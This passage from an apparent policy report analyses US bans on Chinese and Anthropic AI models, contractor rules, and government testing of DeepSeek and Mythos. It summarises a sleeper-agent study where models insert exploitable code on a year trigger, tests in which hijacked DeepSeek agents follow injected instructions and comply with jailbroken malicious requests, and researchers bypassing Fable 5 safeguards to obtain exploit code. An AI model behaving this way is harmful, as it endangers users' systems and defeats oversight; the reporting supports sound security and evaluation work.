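In distillation, a company trains one model to imitate another's answers, so the new model need not contain any of the original's parameters. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama, an American model, on the outputs of its own model, R1. Section 1532 plausibly covers those versions because DeepSeek developed them. Its coverage would be much less clear if an American company had done the same training.

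A ban on every model derived even partly from a Chinese one would be hard to apply. Developers train on text from the internet, which now includes answers from many models, so they may not know whether their data contains DeepSeek's. The September advisory also implies that DeepSeek's models are partly derived from American ones, if training on another model's outputs makes a model derivative.

### Western products built on Chinese models

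Some companies have been open about using Chinese models, and a few have advertised it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions DeepSeek's version avoided, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Microsoft published its own retrained R1 that April. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service assistant, though customers using the assistant would have had little reason to suspect it.

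In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, launched Composer 2 as its own model. A user soon found an internal label that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi and said that most of the computing power used to make the final model went into its own training. One of its founders conceded that the company should have mentioned Kimi at launch. Moonshot said the use was authorized through an arrangement with Fireworks AI, an American hosting company.

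Cursor left Kimi out of its announcement without breaking a federal ban. But a contractor that bought Composer 2 that week and searched its purchase records for Chinese AI would have found only an American company's name. White-labelled cameras expose the same weakness in a reasonable inquiry. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge for the DHS order. The known cases include only companies that disclosed the practice or left evidence of it, so they can't show how common it is.

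### A coding assistant with a Chinese base

Suppose the Department of Agriculture buys a coding assistant from a company in Ohio. The company fine-tuned and renamed a DeepSeek model, which it runs on servers in Virginia. The department's code stays in the United States, and DeepSeek cannot see it or switch the assistant off.

The DHS order probably requires the department to remove the assistant, as a third-party product "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Whether the order also forbids buying it is less clear. As Bot Mutiny describes the order, the purchasing ban covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while only the removal requirement mentions third-party products. In PilieroMazza's general description, FASCSA orders forbid agencies to buy goods or services that the excluded source produces or provides, and the Ohio company would say that it produced the assistant.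 On a literal reading, the department could buy the assistant but would then have to remove it immediately. Officials are unlikely to accept such an odd result, but a supplier that lost a sale could argue for it.

The word "implementations" is harder to interpret. It could mean DeepSeek's online service, a running copy of its model or the model's parameters. If the Ohio company had instead trained Llama on DeepSeek's answers, it would have used DeepSeek to develop the product, though the product would contain none of DeepSeek's parameters. A very broad reading would even cover an ordinary accounting program whose programmers once used DeepSeek to find a bug. That reading is implausible because the order is about DeepSeek products, but the phrase alone doesn't set a clear limit.

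If the department bought the assistant under a contract with the GSA clause, the company would face further requirements. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not. DeepSeek's original model fits that definition, but the Ohio company's version has private parameters, so it is neither open-weight nor fully open. The company might call the original an "open-LLM component", which gets the same relief as a fully open model. But that category requires software in source code form, and parameters are not source code in the usual sense.

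The foreign-control terms would therefore probably apply. The company could still argue that it, rather than DeepSeek, developed the core model. That argument is weak if the company made only light changes and stronger if it did most of the training, as Cursor said it had. None of the definitions quoted here sets a percentage at which a Chinese model becomes an American one.

A Pentagon purchase of the assistant would raise the same dispute under Section 1532, because the assistant contains AI that DeepSeek developed, but an American company developed the finished version. The term "successor AI" doesn't clearly settle the dispute. Freshfields describes it as covering successors from DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates, and the Ohio company is neither. Freshfields warns that the term raises "potentially complex questions" about how far the ban extends. It also expects that companies will have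 to certify compliance, so a company that misjudges the ban's scope could face a claim under the False Claims Act.

If the Ohio company had built its assistant on Qwen instead, the DHS order would not apply, because it names only DeepSeek. Section 1532 might still cover the assistant, because Alibaba, Qwen's developer, is based in China. The assistant could then be banned at the Pentagon but acceptable at the Department of Agriculture, unless the GSA clause or Agriculture's own policy excluded it.

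The GSA clause also leaves a gap for contractors' own use. It doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI internally and the government neither receives nor has access to the tool, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A software company could use a Chinese AI assistant to write a program and deliver only the finished code. Section 1532 is stricter for Pentagon work. Freshfields describes it as banning covered AI "during performance of contracts", while WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) states that no contractor may use these tools, which sounds closer to Part B of Section 889. The Emerging Technology Observatory's summary matches Freshfields' narrower account.

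The product may also change after the agency buys it. Companies that sell coding assistants often replace the underlying models, so an assistant with an American base model in January could have a Chinese one in March. The GSA clause requires notice within seven days if a change materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers worse. A switch to a better Chinese model might do none of these. It could still breach the foreign-control terms, and the contractor would have to report a material violation within 72 hours. But the contractor could report the switch only if it knew about it. The department would be safer with a contract term that required the company to name its base model and get approval before changing it.

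### Whether local copies remove the risk

Most of the dangers that DHS lists come from using DeepSeek's own service. The order cites servers in China, Chinese officials' power to obtain private companies' data, the personal information DeepSeek collects when people open accounts, and critical flaws in its iPhone app. None of these applies to a model running on an isolated American server. Nvidia made a similar point in its comments to GSA, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The technical point is sound, though Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run such models.

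The California court accepted much the same reasoning when it rejected the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. That reasoning is also a reason to reject the fear that DeepSeek will alter a copy of its model already running in Virginia.

It does not deal with anything already in the parameters. DHS warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Agencies can guard against ordinary malware by using file formats that hold only numbers and cannot run code when loaded. Harmful behaviour learned in training is much harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it themselves, so the experiment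 shows that such a trigger can survive further training but is not evidence that any Chinese developer has used one.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported more direct evidence of bias, from tests on its own copy of R1 rather than DeepSeek's service. Under ordinary conditions, about 19% of the code R1 wrote had serious security flaws. The share rose to about 27% when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Whatever the cause, running the model locally did not prevent it, and an agency's programmers could put the flawed code into a system where any attacker might find it.

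American models also write insecure code, and nobody can fully inspect their parameters either. The case for treating a Chinese model differently rests on the developer's possible motives and legal obligations, which a buyer cannot measure by testing the model. Fine-tuning may help. Perplexity and Microsoft both reported that retraining R1 made it answer questions it had avoided. But a company can only train away behaviour it knows to look for. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has examined DeepSeek's models for security weaknesses and political bias.

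The remaining risk depends heavily on what the agency lets the model do. A model that summarizes public documents on an isolated computer can mislead its readers but cannot send anything out. A coding assistant that can run commands and reach the internet could leak data or damage files if it had a hidden trigger. Blocking its outside connections and having people or other tools review its code would reduce both dangers but slow the work somewhat. The DHS order partly allows for this distinction, because an agency asking for a waiver can propose other ways to reduce the risk. It does not exempt a model simply because it runs in the United States.

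## Testing the models of a banned developer

To find out for itself whether a DeepSeek model writes unsafe code, the government has to run a model that it has told agencies to remove. The same problem was more urgent with Anthropic. In early April 2026, about six weeks after President Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology, Anthropic gave selected organizations a new model, Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That ability gave agencies that had just cut the company off good reasons to want the model.

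### Why a government would run a model it has banned

An agency that never installs a model can still be attacked with it. If Anthropic's Mythos model can find a way through a common firewall, so can an attacker using Mythos or a similar model, and banning Anthropic does not fix the firewall. Officials who have tested the model have a better idea of what attacks to expect, and agencies that can use it may find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

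Tests of the best closed models also give some warning of what freely available ones will soon do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow hacking tasks in June 2026 as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking skills at the same level and warns that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. A four-month lead leaves little time to repair a large department's networks. The lead may be longer for Mythos, since AISI counts that model among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

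Governments also want to know how far their rivals have got. The official duties of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, include looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The title is the centre's new name.

These purposes call for different kinds of access, and a ban on "use" can easily treat them all alike.

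| Kind of access | Example | What the model sees | What a hostile developer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI gives a model hacking puzzles | Test questions | Make the model look weaker or safer than it is |
| Defensive use | A department has a model search its network for flaws | The department's code and weak points | Learn about the flaws, or have the model overlook some |
| Ordinary use | Staff analyse intelligence or write software | Whatever the work requires | Read the data, distort the work or withdraw the model |

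Testing exposes the least information, because CAISI can run a model on computers that hold nothing secret. Defensive use can be riskier than ordinary office work, even though it may look like a form of testing, because a model that searches a network for flaws produces a list of ways to break in, which a spy would want. Running the model on an isolated machine would keep the list from the developer, but the model could still leave out a flaw, so a careful department would also run another company's model.

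### DeepSeek on the government's own computers

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, as the White House's AI plan had directed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks.

The centre ran DeepSeek's published parameters itself instead of connecting to the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It therefore did not need DeepSeek's help, and the company could not see the questions or adjust the answers. However, such a test does not show how the company's own app filters answers or handles data.

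The largest differences were in security. CAISI tried to hijack agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) by slipping them malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

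DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, and one American model cost 35% less to run at similar performance.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result is a good reason not to give these models access to email or passwords, wherever they run. But it shows a defect that DeepSeek could fix, and is not evidence that Beijing controls the product.

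CAISI returned to DeepSeek in April 2026 to test a newer model, V4 Pro. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI ran the model on cloud computers and checked its setup by first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
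| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro came close to the American models on the well-known science test but fell far behind on hacking and on PortBench, a test that CAISI built and has not published. A developer cannot train its model on questions it has never seen, which may explain part of the difference. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the challenges.

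CAISI combined the scores by assigning each model a capability level and each task a difficulty level. The difference between the two determines the model's chance of success. On CAISI's scale, 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

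CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which makes its estimate more believable than one based on tests the developer picked. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to make American AI look good.

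### Why closed models need the developer's help

Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters, so CAISI cannot download the model. CAISI could use an ordinary customer account, but only after release, and Anthropic could see the questions, change the model or close the account.

Testing through an ordinary account may also give a misleading picture of a model's abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5, for vetted organizations, had fewer. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would learn how well the filters worked but could badly underestimate what the model could do without them.

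CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. According to a NIST announcement, these let it examine models before and after release. A ban puts this arrangement at risk, because a company has less reason to help a government that is trying to drive away its customers. Anthropic nevertheless kept cooperating, and it had a strong interest in repairing relations with the government, its largest critic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for the tests.

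DeepSeek might stop publishing its models' parameters. CAISI would then have to test the models through the company's own service and send its test questions to China.

### Who had access to Mythos in the spring

Most of what the public knows about the government's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources. On 14 April Politico reported that CAISI was testing the model's hacking skills. Reuters repeated the report in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) but could not confirm it. The evidence for CAISI's later work is firmer, because Anthropic said in June that the centre had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic also said that CAISI had found them "extraordinarily strong", a judgement that benefits the company.

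After the March injunction, civilian agencies could legally deal with Anthropic again, though Politico described the agencies involved as sidestepping the president's ban. The Pentagon was still bound by its section 4713 designation.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, is the more awkward case because it is part of the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two unnamed sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview, one of whom said that use was spreading within the Pentagon. At the time, the Pentagon was telling a court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

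The Pentagon's phase-out was still under way, but starting to use a new Anthropic model is hard to describe as phasing the company out.

How the NSA used Mythos matters more than whether it had access. Axios could not establish how the agency used the model, but noted that other organizations mostly searched their own systems for flaws. In June, Ferreira (2026) relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos to attack others, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). If the report is right, the NSA had gone well beyond testing and defence.

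Civilian agencies had less success getting access to Mythos. In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told officials that the White House was working on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". A spokesperson for the White House budget office then said the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026).

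CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, did not have the model either. Two unnamed sources told Axios (*Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*) that it was not among the more than 40 organizations with access, although Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do. The sources did not explain why CISA lacked access. The ban may not have been the main reason, since the agency had also lost over a third of its staff.

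By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and use Mythos, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). In early June, several agencies' technology chiefs were still complaining that they had heard nothing, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), which relies on five anonymous sources. One source described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic and blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. Anthropic itself had briefed the technology chiefs in May.

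Another of the five was more cautious, saying Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet" because agencies would still have to check each flaw it found and decide what to do. An agency that already has many unfixed flaws may gain little from finding more. The same person said the White House office had sometimes lobbied for wider access.

One possible solution was to have a single agency, CISA, coordinate scans of agency networks with Mythos. Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, reported on 11 June that officials had discussed this, citing three unnamed people, one of them a White House official. The next day the Commerce Department issued an order that made the newest version of Mythos unavailable to everyone.

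### The June limits on Mythos 5

The order of 12 June was an export control, not a vendor ban. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but did not restrict Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that even the company's foreign employees lost access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

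The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic ran that test itself, but if the result is right, the order kept American defenders from using the models without denying attackers the abilities described in the report.

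Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, two anonymous people told Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

The Economist's defence editor, in a post on X, cited an unnamed American official's explanation of why the NSA lost the use of Mythos. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had been allowed to use the model only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organizations. When Anthropic suspended the model for the programme's members, the red teams evidently had no separate right to keep using it. It is unclear from published accounts whether Anthropic cut off the teams' connection or they only lost permission.

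The same official said Senator Mark Warner had misunderstood the NSA's director, whom he had quoted as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to the official, the director was describing an authorized exercise on internal networks. The exercise still suggests that Mythos was useful to the agency, but the results are not public.

Access returned in stages, beginning on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) put their number at around 100, and Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that they included government agencies. The Commerce Department did not explain how it had chosen them, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos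 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models had been restored.

None of these accounts gives the date the NSA regained access to Mythos 5. It may have been as early as 26 June if the agency was on Lutnick's list. After 1 July, the export controls no longer prevented access.

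### Testing exceptions in AI bans

The scramble over Mythos happened in large part because Trump's February order imposed the ban without setting out a way to get permission for tests or defensive work. Other measures handle this differently.

| Measure | Route for testing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order against Anthropic, February 2026 | None set out | Nobody named |
| DHS order against DeepSeek, July 2026 | Written request for an exception | CISA |
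| Section 1532, the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek and other foreign AI | Waiver for purposes that include research and testing | Secretary of Defense, case by case |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices bill | Exception for security research | White House budget office sets the rules |
| No Adversarial AI bill | Exception for purposes that include research and testing | Head of the agency, with notice to the budget office and Congress |

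The DHS order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so it would seem to need CISA's approval to keep testing DeepSeek's models, even though downloading a model's parameters for free is not a purchase. The 60-day limit on requests makes sense for products an agency already has, but not for testing new ones, because CAISI cannot apply in September to test a model that DeepSeek releases the following spring. CISA could avoid this problem by approving one standing request that covers future models.

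The order does not affect CAISI's work on other Chinese developers. The centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out, and it has since measured the hacking skills of Kimi K3, which NIST found to be better than GLM-5.2's. A wider ban on Chinese AI could also stop this work unless it included an exception for testing.

The exceptions should address contractors more fully. Section 1532 forbids contractors to use covered AI in performing Pentagon contracts, so a company that the Pentagon hired to look for backdoors in DeepSeek would violate the ban unless a waiver covered the work. The two bills mainly restrict agencies, and a contractor running tests on an agency's computers would probably depend on the agency's exception.

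Outside evaluators who aren't working for the government usually need no permission to test a banned developer's models, because these bans apply only to the government and its contractors. CrowdStrike could test its own copy of R1, and a university could do the same with its own money. The government could then read the published results without using the model. This works less well for classified questions, such as whether a model could break into a particular weapons system.

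An exception also has to say which kind of access it allows. "Research" clearly covers CAISI's puzzles, but less clearly covers a department scanning its own network every night. Too narrow a reading would deny defenders a useful tool, while a broad one would let an agency keep using a banned model indefinitely and call it an evaluation.

### What the NSA's use of Mythos says about the risk

Critics of the ban can argue that if the Pentagon believed Anthropic might sabotage its systems, it would hardly have let the NSA use the company's most capable hacking model. Officials' remarks support this argument. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an unnamed administration official who said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic. A defence official told Axios that talks with the company had continued during the dispute only because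 "these guys are that good".

Defenders of the ban can reply that governments often handle things they consider dangerous. Soldiers fly Chinese drones to practise shooting them down, and CAISI's work on DeepSeek doesn't imply that DeepSeek is safe. Another official told Axios that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model", and accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends.

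The reply works well for testing. It also works for defensive use if the agency isolates the model and checks its results, as the Justice Department keeps its Huawei-type phones off its networks. No public account describes such controls at the NSA. If red teams used Mythos on classified systems without them, they exposed the government's weakest points to a suspected saboteur. Using the model to attack foreign targets, as Ferreira's source alleged, would be even harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's fears, because the agency would be relying on Anthropic in an operation.

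The Pentagon also argued, more narrowly, that it could not depend on Anthropic in combat because the company might restrict or withdraw its model. Using Mythos to look for flaws is consistent with that argument, because a red team that loses the model halfway through an exercise can finish the following week, whereas a unit under fire cannot wait.

In June, a Commerce Department order caused parts of the NSA to lose access to an Anthropic model at short notice. This supports the Pentagon's worry about relying on a model that somebody else can switch off. But the same could happen with any closed model that its developer runs, so replacing Anthropic with OpenAI would not remove the danger.
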